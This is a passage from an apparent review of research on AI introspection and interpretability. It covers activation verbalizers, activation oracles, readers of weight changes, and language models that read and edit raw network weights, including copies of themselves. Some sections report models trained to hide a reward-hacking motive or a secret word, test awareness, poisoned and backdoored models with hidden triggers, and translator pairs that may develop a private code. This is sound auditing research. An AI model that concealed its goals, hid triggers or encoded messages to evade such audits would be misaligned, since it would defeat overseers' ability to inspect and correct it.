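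In a new conversation, they asked each model how heavily it had weighted each attribute. The reports had a correlation of 0.54 with GPT-4o's choices and 0.50 with GPT-4o mini's, where 1 would be perfect. The original models' guesses had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense alone doesn't explain the reports' accuracy. Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to about 0.75 for kinds of product the examples didn't cover. It also improved the models' reports about preferences they had before the experiment.

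Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may have given the models stored facts about their preferences, which the models could recall without monitoring how they make decisions. An outsider can also calculate a model's preferences by giving it many choices, as the researchers did to check the models' reports.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, examined what happens inside models with this kind of training. They used Qwen3 models of several sizes and trained only a small set of added weights, called an *adapter*. All the models learned to make the right choices, but only the largest, with 32 billion weights, learned to report its new preferences accurately, although nobody had trained it to report anything. Its reports became accurate late in training. At an early checkpoint, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences,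 but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. At a later checkpoint, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83.

The researchers then removed parts of the adapter to see where the preferences were stored. In the later model, the preferences were stored five or six layers earlier. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the parts of the model that put information into words can use a preference only if it is available early enough. They tested this on the model with 14 billion weights. Its reports were inaccurate when they trained all 40 layers, but much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

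The researchers also trained 32 pairs of models on one character each. Both models in a pair made good choices, but only one gave accurate reports. For each model, the researchers estimated which parts of the adapter mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern, the similarity between the two averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. An accurate report was more likely to come from the same weights as the choices it described. This is evidence of grounding, and researchers can find it without understanding the report.

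The scores of the two groups overlapped, so the method can't yet show whether a particular model is reliable. An accurate model with low similarity may be what Atkinson and colleagues call a correct confabulator, a model that gives the right answer for reasons unrelated to how it decides.

Even an accurate report covers very little of what the weights contain. By a rough count, the adapter for the largest model has 67 million weights, while the model's reports on 100 characters contain 500 numbers. Those numbers describe the model's preferences, but not which weights produce them or how. Lindsey's test is similarly limited, because a model that correctly names "dust" has identified one concept in its activations but hasn't explained how it computes anything. None of these experiments gave a model its own weights to examine.

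## Tools that put a model's activations and weight changes into words

Models learn to answer questions about themselves mostly from text about people and other models. Researchers can instead train a translator, a second model that takes the first model's activations as input and describes them in English. This is difficult because nobody has a list of activations paired with correct descriptions to train it on.

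### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to do without such a list. They train two copies of a model to turn an activation into English and back:

1. The original model, whose weights stay fixed, reads some text. The researchers record its residual stream at one token, usually about two thirds of the way through the layers.
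2. The first copy, the *verbalizer*, receives this list of numbers in its prompt, in the place where a token's entry from the lookup table would normally go. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The second copy, the *reconstructor*, receives only the description and tries to produce the original numbers.
4. The squared distance between the original and the reconstruction is the error, and training adjusts both copies to reduce it.

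The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the activation at that layer comes from a model that has just read a fixed prompt containing a description, so another trained step has to convert it into the activation the researchers want. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, but the verbalizer learns by trial and error because gradients cannot pass through a choice of words. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the more successful ones more likely.

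This procedure doesn't require the descriptions to be readable. In early experiments, some pairs got better at reconstruction while their text turned into gibberish. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text that came before each activation.

They measure success by the *fraction of variance explained*:

fraction explained = 1 − (error of the reconstruction ÷ error of always guessing the average activation)

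If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the fraction is 0.7. Training on summaries gets the pair to about 0.3 or 0.4, and the full training raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Anthropic has used the method to look for things its models represent but don't state in their output. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions suggested Claude represented being tested on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody can check these figures directly, but measured test awareness tended to fall when the researchers made test questions more realistic, as it should if the descriptions reflect what the model represents.

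A harder test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive. Researchers had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit most of these biases, such as by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent auditing the model had to discover the motive. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the translator and less than 3% of the time without it, even when it had other interpretability tools.

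The success rate is low, and the improvement is hard to interpret. The verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights contained information about the Oxford study. It could have mentioned the study from memory without finding it in the activation. The source of a correct lead may not matter to an auditor, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether the tool reads activations.

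### Why training does not remove false statements

The descriptions contain many false statements about the text the model has read. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that was not in the passage. The descriptions became more informative during training, but the rate of false statements stayed about the same.

The error measure may explain this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single statements from descriptions and found that removing a true statement usually hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one. But removing a false statement hurt more if it was related to the text. The reconstructor can still use the name of the wrong Korean source to infer that the passage is about Korean history, so training is unlikely to eliminate the mistake. General statements about the theme were true more often than details were, and statements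 that the verbalizer repeated for several tokens in a row were also more likely to be true. These are useful rules of thumb, but the researchers could test them only on statements about the text, not on those about the model's reasoning.

The two copies could also develop a private code. The researchers paraphrased descriptions, reordered their parts and translated them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. This rules out a code that depends on exact wording, but not one based on meaning. If the copies used "sailor" to stand for anger, the French word for sailor would work equally well.

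*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) looked for such codes in an artificial setting where the right answers were known. Pairs trained together consistently developed false wording that the reconstruction depended on. The paper proposes training the original model so that simple detectors can read chosen facts from its activations. In the artificial setting, new translators then stated those facts correctly. But this changes the model under study, and someone has to decide in advance which facts matter.

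### Answering questions about an activation

An *activation oracle* answers questions about activations instead of describing them freely. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) put question marks in the oracle's prompt as placeholders, followed by a question such as whether the text is positive. After the oracle's second layer, they add the recorded activations at the placeholders, scaled to the size of the activations already there.

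Unlike the autoencoder, an oracle needs training examples with known answers. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million. In some, the oracle had to describe instructions the model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. In others, it had to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest, it had to give the words just before or after the recorded activations. Training an oracle for the 8-billion-weight model Qwen3-8B took only ten hours on one processor.

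They then tested the oracles on models with secrets. Other researchers had fine-tuned 20 models to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool for reading activations. On a task with hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier tool 52%. The oracle came from the original model and had never learned the secrets, which makes these results cleaner in one way than the audit of Haiku. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with an autoencoder trained for the original model. They gave it the difference between the activations of the original and fine-tuned models, and its output revealed the secret word for most of the fine-tuned models.

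Outside such tests, it is hard to tell how an oracle gets its answers. It could roughly reconstruct the text from the activation and answer from that, a problem that *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) makes the reconstruction visible by having one model reconstruct the text from the activation and another answer using only the reconstruction, which a person can compare with the original.

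A question can also lead an oracle to make up an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of their oracles about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, it invented an explanation about memorable brand names. Rewording a question could change an oracle's score by 10 percentage points. The researchers therefore prefer unprompted descriptions. If an oracle says yes when asked whether a model has inferred that the user is Russian, that is weaker evidence than an unprompted description that mentions Russian.

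### The Jacobian lens

The *Jacobian lens* is a way to find the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, immediately or later, and it needs no trained translator. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper from July 2026, introduces the method.

Suppose that raising one number in a middle layer by 1 raises the score of the word "bug" by 0.1 in one prompt, by 0.6 in another and by 0.2 in a third. The average is 0.3, so for every unit of that number the lens adds 0.3 to the score of "bug", whatever the prompt. The real calculation does this for all the numbers in the residual stream at once and averages over 1,000 prompts. Leaving out a scaling step, the result is

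word scores = W × J × h

where h is the activation, J is the grid of average effects on the last layer, and W is the grid that the model itself uses to turn its last layer into scores for tokens. Averaging matters because a number might promote "bug" in one prompt for reasons specific to that prompt.

The output is a ranked list of words. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. For a model trained to write malicious code, it included "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests it included "fake" and "fictional", and removing the directions for those words from the activations could make the model behave harmfully when it otherwise had not.

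The lens is a fixed calculation, so it can't make up a story as a verbalizer can, but a person has to guess how the words fit together. It finds only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version that sorts activations into groups and mostly ignores the groups that add noise to the average. Most of a model's features lie outside the set that even a perfect lens could detect. The Anthropic paper concludes that models can report and reason with only a small part of what they compute.

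### Whether a model is its own best translator

Most of these translators start as copies of the model they translate. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this usually works better than starting from another model. The reason may be privileged access, meaning that a model can know things about itself that an outsider can't.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared several translators for Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each one to describe features that a sparse autoencoder had found, then tested it on new features and on ordinary activations. The first score in the table measures how closely the descriptions matched reference labels, and the second measures how well someone could predict activations from them. Both are out of 100.

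| Translator | New features | Ordinary activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the same model | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chatbot version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with a pre-trained converter | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The same model outperformed both Qwen and a Llama model almost nine times its size. It also needed few examples, reaching 71% to 89% of its final scores with 0.8% of the training features, while Qwen reached 24% to 66%.

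But its predecessor did just as well, and the 70B model improved a great deal when the researchers first trained a converter to match its activations to those of the smaller model. The advantage may therefore come from similarity rather than self-knowledge. An activation is a list of numbers in a format that the model's own layers already use. A closely related model shares most of that format, so it has less to learn than a dissimilar one. Li and colleagues say that similar activations seem to predict good explanations, though they still call the advantage privileged access.

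They found larger gaps in two other tasks, where the translator had to predict what Qwen3-8B would do after a change. When an activation was changed, Qwen itself was exactly right 64.0% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 54.1%. When a hint was removed from a question, the figures were 83.4% and 58.1%. These comparisons didn't include a close relative of Qwen, so they can't separate self-knowledge from similarity between models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) has the same limitation. It found that a model's explanations of its answers were more useful for predicting its behavior than explanations by other models, including stronger ones, but all the other models came from different families.

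### Describing what fine-tuning changed

Researchers have also trained models to describe changes in weights. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, first made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of a model, each with its own hidden topic. One version brought up basketball only when the user's message began with a particular code. The researchers knew every topic because they had chosen it.

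They then trained a single adapter on 4,660 of these versions, so that any of them with the adapter attached would name the topic it had been trained on when asked. The model runs with its changed weights rather than reading them as numbers, and the adapter learns to turn their effect into an answer.

With the adapter, the answers from the 100 held-back versions scored 4.76 out of 5. Without it, the models' answers to the same direct question scored 1.21, and guesses based on their answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter did nearly as well when an invisible character triggered the topic instead of a code, although it had not been trained on that kind of trigger. This is impressive because a person testing the model from outside would have to find the trigger by chance.

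In a second experiment, each version was trained on 100 news stories about one event, and a new adapter was trained to produce a headline for them. This adapter also beat the simpler methods. However, an adapter trained for one of the two tasks was essentially useless for the other. Each adapter had learned to answer a single question that specifies what kind of answer to look for, and somebody investigating an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which question to ask.

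Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) removed that clue in *Imprint Reader*. They trained a complete copy of Qwen3-14B, the Reader, on about 17,000 weight changes, half of which taught the model a fact and half a habit. They temporarily added each change to the Reader's own weights and asked it, in general terms, to summarize what had changed. They objected that earlier readers readily invent descriptions for changes that contain no information, so they also trained it on empty and random changes, for which the right answer was that there was nothing to report.

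In a hundred attempts to describe each new change, the Reader produced at least one correct description for 2% of the facts and 16% of the habits. The Reader is less useful than these rates suggest, because a person who didn't already know the answer couldn't tell which of the hundred descriptions was correct.

The Reader does extract some information. On average, it gave each token of the right description about 13% more probability when the matching change was attached than when another change of the same type was. This makes a 20-token description about 12 times as likely. Chen and colleagues used this weak signal to edit the original model. They described a habit they wanted it to have, calculated which weights the Reader associated with that description, and changed those weights. One edit raised the rate at which the model refused harmful requests from 57.9% to 64.1%. Another raised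 its score on a test of using software tools from 41.69% to 44.60%, without using any examples from the test. So the Reader could help change a model in a chosen way, even though it could rarely describe a change that someone else had made.

### Explanations that keep up with behavior

An accurate description of a model may become wrong after further training. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) studied this with Qwen3-8B. They gave the model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" and asked whether its answer would change without the hint. They trained it on correct explanations of its original behavior, while a second part of the training kept its answers close to the original ones. The answers still drifted a little, so some of the explanations it was learning from no longer matched its behavior.

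On new questions where the old and new behavior called for different explanations, the model's explanation fit its new behavior 79% of the time. The figure was 82% when the model judged people in stories from Reddit, and 63% when it explained whether it would refuse a request. The training examples had never described this new behavior. When the researchers left out the part that held the answers steady, the model's explanations fit its old behavior better than its new behavior.

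Guo and colleagues also copied activations from one question to another and measured the effects on the answer and on the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without the steadying part. The explanation therefore seems to use many of the same activations as the answer. The request for an explanation contains the original question, though, so the model could be working out its answer again rather than introspecting in a strong sense. Still, developers would benefit from not having to write new explanations after every change. The researchers don't yet know exactly when the method works. They think the training explanations have to stay close enough to the model's current behavior, but one of their experiments, with different learning rates, counts against this.

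Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want to make agreement between a model's descriptions and its behavior a general goal of training. Training usually scores each answer separately. They propose to add a score for how well several answers fit together:

total score = ordinary score + λ × consistency score

If a model says it would refuse a request and then complies, the consistency score falls. Training can raise the score by correcting the description, which Pres and colleagues call self-description, or by changing the behavior, which they call self-alignment. They hope that each will help the other.

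A model can be consistently wrong, which is one reason to keep the ordinary score as well as measuring consistency. In one experiment, consistency training made specially prepared models flatter users more. A description can also come true because the behavior changed to match it, which doesn't require any insight. For example, someone can say "I get up at six" and then make it true by setting an alarm.

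### Whether a trained copy counts as the system itself

In most of these experiments, the weights of the model being explained stay fixed, and a copy with different weights writes the description. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense. Guo and colleagues come closer by having one model both give the answers and explain them, but its explanations cover only whether removing part of the prompt would change the answer.

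A model that read text translations of its own activations would have the same text as its makers and the same trouble telling which statements are true. A copy of the model has a head start in reading the format of the activations, but the makers can use it as easily as the model can.

The translations also describe content, not how the model processes it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that theirs can't show what algorithm a model runs or how it combines information across layers. These tools could help a model predict its own behavior, or help people predict it, even if neither knows how the model works.

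### Checking a translation without knowing the answer

In most of the tests above, the researchers planted the secrets, so they already knew the right answers. Such tests show that a tool can work, but not whether a particular description of an ordinary model is true.

One way to check a description without knowing the correct answer is to edit it and see whether the model's behavior changes to match. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyme about a carrot, and the verbalizer's description suggested that the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time, and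 some of the results were odd.

Another way to test descriptions is to see whether they help anyone predict what a model will do. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this on unexpected behavior that models showed without special training. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two values from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An AI agent read conversations like this one and predicted whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behavior.

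None of the tools tested (activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders) improved the agent's predictions. They sometimes gave the agent a useful clue, but just as often they missed the relevant fact or misled it. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behavior itself, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. This matters because many people want explanations in order to know causes. The result doesn't cover behavior that a model hides, where the same kinds of tools have helped. The agent also already had the whole conversation to reason from.

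Anyone who can run the model can also make an edit and see what happens, which is more reliable than any description. Descriptions may therefore be most useful for suggesting what to test. An early version of Opus 4.6 once answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian before the model reached the word "vodka" in the message, which suggested that the word wasn't the cause. The researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. They began to suspect the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

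## Language models that read and rewrite raw weights

The trained readers of weight changes run a model with its changed weights, without receiving the numbers themselves. A language model can also receive the numbers directly, either as text in its prompt or as a file it can open with code. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, an MIT blog post published on November 2, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can tell what a small network does from its raw weights, repair faulty networks and write working ones from scratch, all without gradient descent. They call this *weight-space programming* and expect language models to soon optimize networks by reasoning about their weights.

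### Eight experiments with different rules

Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that the MIT post makes several techniques look like one. In some experiments, Astra had only the numbers in its prompt. In others it could analyze the weights with Python programs, and sometimes it could also run the network on batches of examples. Honnibal sorted the experiments by what they allowed:

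| Task | Weights | Python | Running the network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,253 | No | No | 4 of 4 right |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 24,000 | No | No | 3 of 3 right |
| Repair a network that drives a car | 172,000 | No | No, but one recorded failure | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
| Write networks for three games | 20,000 each | No | No | Far ahead of a trained network in one game |
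| Name a small text model's language | 7.2 million | Yes | No | 3 of 3 right |
| Write a network that plays Go | 1.5 million | Yes | Up to 50 batches | Beat trained networks |
| Pick the flatterer out of two models | 270 million | Yes | No | Failed |
| The same, seeing the models' attention patterns | 270 million | Yes | Up to 16 texts | 3 of 3 right |
| Improve a language model's math | 800 million | Yes | Up to 50 batches | 7.9% to 48.1% |

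The networks Astra worked on from raw numbers alone had at most 172,000 weights, and it had Python in every experiment on a language model. Whether it had Python matters because human researchers already use Python to analyze weights, while nobody reads them as a list. Honnibal argues that one technique that could both write a small network from scratch and improve a large one would imply a deep ability, but Astra used different techniques for the two tasks.

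Takehi and colleagues released every prompt, reply and program, which makes their evidence unusually easy to check. Maier (2026) credits them for this in *Weight-Space Programming* before criticizing several of their conclusions.

### Naming a game from its weights

The four game networks play simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a 10 × 10 grid. Each has five inputs for every square, which indicate the player, moving objects, rewards, obstacles and the previous frame. Astra's prompt identified each input.

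Each of the 500 inputs represents one kind of object on one square and connects to 32 neurons, which accounts for 16,000 of the 17,253 weights. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) used three lines of code to draw a picture of these weights, coloring each input's square by the overall size of its 32 weights. For Breakout, the player's squares form a line along the bottom, where the paddle moves. If an input is never active during training, gradient descent leaves its weights at their small starting values, so the picture shows where each kind of object appeared.

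Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the main small-network experiments in three days at the Alan Turing Institute in London. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game in all 12 attempts. When the researchers shuffled the weights, both models did no better than chance, so they were using the numbers.

In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) got correct answers for three of the games from a much smaller open model, which took 46 minutes on Pac-Man. When Goworek and colleagues tested the same model, it was right in 50 of 132 attempts (38%), compared with 17 of 116 (15%) when the weights were shuffled. The model therefore did better with the real weights, but it is much less reliable than Willison's three successes in a row suggest.

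To test whether Astra was reading more than the layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three other games. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the action that normally does nothing. Astra found the nine holes and named the game every time, but incorrectly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. In the second, the player is an asteroid falling toward a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described an agent moving down past hazards to a moving target, never identified the ship as the source of the hazards, and called the game Frogger in all three runs.

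The third game is a shooter in which "up" and "down" fire shots. In one run out of three, Astra reasoned that a player who never leaves the middle row must be using those actions for something else, and guessed that they fire at targets above and below. This guess went beyond describing the picture, but Astra gave it only 64% confidence, and in the other two runs it thought the player was catching the targets. Astra mostly missed the rules the network follows, which an auditor usually needs to know.

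A model can also fill gaps with what it remembers about popular datasets. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 no tools and all the weights of several image classifiers, about 125,000 per classifier. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten categories, it named the dataset with about 90% confidence. It had found real evidence in the output weights, which divide the categories into vehicles and animals.

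Ahmed then moved the vehicles to different positions in the list of outputs. Opus 5.5 still found the two groups, but it named the categories in CIFAR-10's usual order, so it mistook the airplane output for the bird output. It also guessed that all three networks trained on pictures of fast food had been trained on CIFAR-10, and it thought a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy was for classifying animal photographs. Even when the weights were shuffled, its best guess was CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence.

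Opus 5.5 was much better at arithmetic. It correctly calculated that one network had trained for about three steps before Ahmed stopped it. Ahmed concludes that the model combines accurate local calculations with assumptions about familiar datasets, and finds no sign that it traces how the middle layers connect inputs to outputs. Ahmed tested only Opus 5.5 and ran most of the tests once, so Astra may do better.

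### Writing a network that plays Breakout

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Astra read a description of the game and its source code, then wrote all 20,486 weights of a network in one reply. The network scored 517 points. A network of the same design scored 25 after Takehi and colleagues trained it for 500 million steps with PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error. Astra's networks scored lower than the trained ones in Seaquest (53 to 89) and Asterix (53 to 55).

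The trained Breakout network was a weak baseline. Goworek and colleagues point to a well-tuned PPO that reached 679, though its setup and scoring may have differed. Their Astra networks scored 514, 550 and 307. To rule out that Astra was reproducing a memorized network, they also asked it for networks that play a left-right mirror image of the game and an upside-down version. These averaged 515 on both, while the network for ordinary Breakout scored almost nothing on either.

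Astra's network looks very different from a trained one. Only 815 of its weights are nonzero, and it uses just 6 of the 32 neurons in its first layer. Two of these track the ball's direction, and four predict the column where the ball will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle toward that column. The network ignores the bricks. Some weights are as large as 1,000, so a small change in a neuron's input switches it fully on or off.

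Goworek and colleagues suspected that Astra had thought of a program and translated it into weights, so they tried to reverse the translation. They gave the weights to Astra and Opus 5.5 and asked each for an equivalent Python program. They let the models analyze the weights with code but told them not to run the network. Astra took about four minutes and Opus about six. Both programs chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested.

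This explanation is more complete than the one ARC has for its trained network with 432 weights, because the Breakout network had a design to recover. GPT-5.6 Sol, which could not write a strong Breakout network, also decompiled Astra's network perfectly, so a model doesn't need to be very advanced to read a network of this kind.

Earlier models could already write programs that play the games. In July 2026, Opus 5 wrote a Breakout program that scored 580, but its network for the same game scored about 31. Astra's networks score half to two thirds as much as its own programs. So the new ability is mainly to translate a program into weights, and the programs still score higher. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) found a similar result with unpublished games, where the networks that models wrote could play new levels and came close to the models' own Python programs but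 did not beat them.

Most tasks that people train networks for can't be done by a short program. Goworek and colleagues therefore asked Astra to write a network that recognizes handwritten digits, again in one reply and without seeing any images. Astra designed detectors for strokes and loops, which worked fairly well for 0s and 1s and badly for 9s. Its three networks were right 50% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Training the same network gives 97%, and the much simpler method of comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gives 82%.

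Nobody seems to have trained language models to read and rewrite raw weights on purpose. Goworek and colleagues suspect the ability came from further training of existing models, perhaps on long programming tasks. Their evidence is indirect. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra all split text into tokens the same way, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that OpenAI built them on the same original model.

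### How an edit stopped a model from repeating itself

The best-known result concerns Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model that often gets stuck repeating the same few lines while it reasons. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra had to improve the model's math by editing its weights, using Python and 50 batches of runs. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prompt named looping as a possible problem but didn't suggest a fix.

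Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, used the published logs to explain what Astra did:

1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. One text in each pair reasoned productively, and the other was a version of it that went in circles.
2. It ran Qwen on all eight and averaged the residual stream over the texts of each kind. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the *loop direction*, u.
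3. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, w, to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. If part of w points along u, the neuron pushes the model toward looping whenever it is active.
4. Astra subtracted a multiple, α, of that part:

new w = w − α(u · w)u

Suppose u is (1, 0) and a neuron adds (0.2, 0.5). With α = 1, the neuron adds (0, 0.5) and no longer pushes toward looping. With α = 6, it adds (−1, 0.5), so it pushes away from looping five times as hard as it originally pushed toward it.

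Astra chose the strength α by experiment. The original model answered about 9% of practice problems correctly. Setting α to 1 for every neuron in two layers raised this to 33%, and setting it to 3 raised it to 48%. The same kind of edit along a random direction gave only 12.5%, so the direction mattered. The final version used α = 6 on 64 neurons in each layer and reached 55%. Editing each neuron changed 1,024 weights, for a total of 131,072, or 0.016% of the model.

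On MATH-500, the share of answers that hit the limit fell from 93% to 33%, and the score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The model also got much better at following instructions, because loops had been spoiling those answers too.

The edit let Qwen finish its answers, but there is little sign that it made the model better at mathematics. Takehi and colleagues acknowledge this and report that Astra could barely improve Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, raising its score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites an independent test in which the unedited Qwen scored 44% to 52% with its long reasoning mode off, as it is by default. If that test is right, the edit gave Qwen about the score it could already get with that mode off.

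Goedecke argues that a competent researcher would have fixed the loops in the same way. This is easy to say after seeing the solution, but researchers had already used the method to stop models from refusing requests, by removing a direction from their weights. Wang and colleagues show that Astra's edit is equivalent to a form of *activation steering*, in which researchers push the activations along a chosen direction while the model runs. They credit Astra with one good decision, using short invented texts, which gave a substantially more effective direction than Qwen's own looping answers did.

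Barry noticed that the slowest part of Astra's work was a standard mathematical problem. Finding the loop direction took 15 minutes, but choosing which neurons to change and by how much took about eight hours. If v is the list of changes, one number per neuron, and h is the list of their activations at a token, the edit pushes that token along u by v · h. Barry asked for the smallest changes that push looping tokens away from u and barely move productive ones. This is a *linear program*, a type of problem that has had efficient solution methods for decades.

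For example, suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 2 on a looping token, and 0 and 2 on a productive one. To push the looping token by −3, the best choice is to change only the first neuron's weight, by −1, which doesn't affect the productive token. With thousands of tokens, the program picks out the neurons that are active mainly during loops.

Barry's solver took about a minute per run. Using Astra's loop direction, it changed 16,291 weights, an eighth as many as Astra, and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, against 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test. With a direction from a simple repetition detector, it scored 47.8%. The linear program did not replace all of Astra's work, because both versions used the two layers that Astra had picked, and Barry saw the shortcut only after studying Astra's logs. But Astra spent most of its time on a task that a conventional algorithm does faster and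 slightly better.

### Looking for hidden behavior

Weight reading would be most useful for finding problems that tests miss. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra two language models with 190 million weights each and said that one was poisoned. The poisoned model produced gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra could read the weights as text but could not run code.

When the researchers mixed the poison in throughout training, Astra picked the right model in 10 of 10 runs. It found that a few rare tokens had trained entries in one model's lookup table but seemingly untouched entries in the other's. Astra thought these tokens were the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish. When the researchers added the poison only at the end of training, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs. Random guessing would get at least 7 right about 17% of the time.

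In a harder test, Astra had to distinguish malicious adapters, which made a model lie or run a scam, from harmless ones that changed the model's tone. It was right in 23 of 32 cases. When the malicious behavior appeared only after a trigger, Astra did no better than chance. It never found a trigger or correctly described what a malicious model did. These backdoors should have been comparatively easy to find because, unlike the cryptographic ones, they weren't designed to survive inspection.

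*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) turned such challenges into a benchmark with 42 tasks. Models have to read, repair and write weights, recognize when an edit is impossible, and compress networks without data. The networks range from 2,000 weights to 7 billion. Claude Opus 5.5 got an overall score of 0.535, compared with 0.466 for Sonnet 5.5, 0.402 for Haiku 5.5 and 0.215 for DeepSeek v4-flash. GPT-6.1 Sol attempted only 38 of the tasks. It scored 0.568 on those, and Opus scored 0.546.

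The best models could read small networks and write working game players, but they could not yet patch language models. They also couldn't distinguish impossible edits from difficult ones, so they couldn't judge when to stop. The repair of Qwen's loops may therefore be an unusually favorable case, with one common fault that a single direction could correct.

### A model that edits a copy of itself

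In all these experiments, the model worked on another network. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave models their own weights to work on. They mainly tested Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. It worked on a copy of its weights, so the ones it was reasoning with never changed.

Each session began with a report on how the model had done on a set of math problems, including how many answers had run out of tokens or ended in repetition. The model could then run up to 200 pieces of Python code on the weights. It could also run the copy up to 20 times, either to record its activations or to compare it with the unedited model on the same problems with the same random seeds. The software blocked gradients and optimizers but provided a function for removing part of a direction from a grid of weights. Astra had made this kind of edit,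 so the model had a strong hint about what to try.

According to the report in one session, 80.5% of answers hit the 4,096-token limit, and 96% of the finished ones were right. The model compared its activations on finished and unfinished answers and first edited late layers, where they differed most, but this made results worse in its tests. It then tried layer 8, calculated a direction from 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers, and removed 5% of that direction from the two weight matrices through which the layer writes to the residual stream. This edit did better in three tests, and the model submitted it.

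The researchers tested the edited model on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each and a limit of 16,384 tokens. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. An edit with no effect would do that well by luck about 4% of the time.

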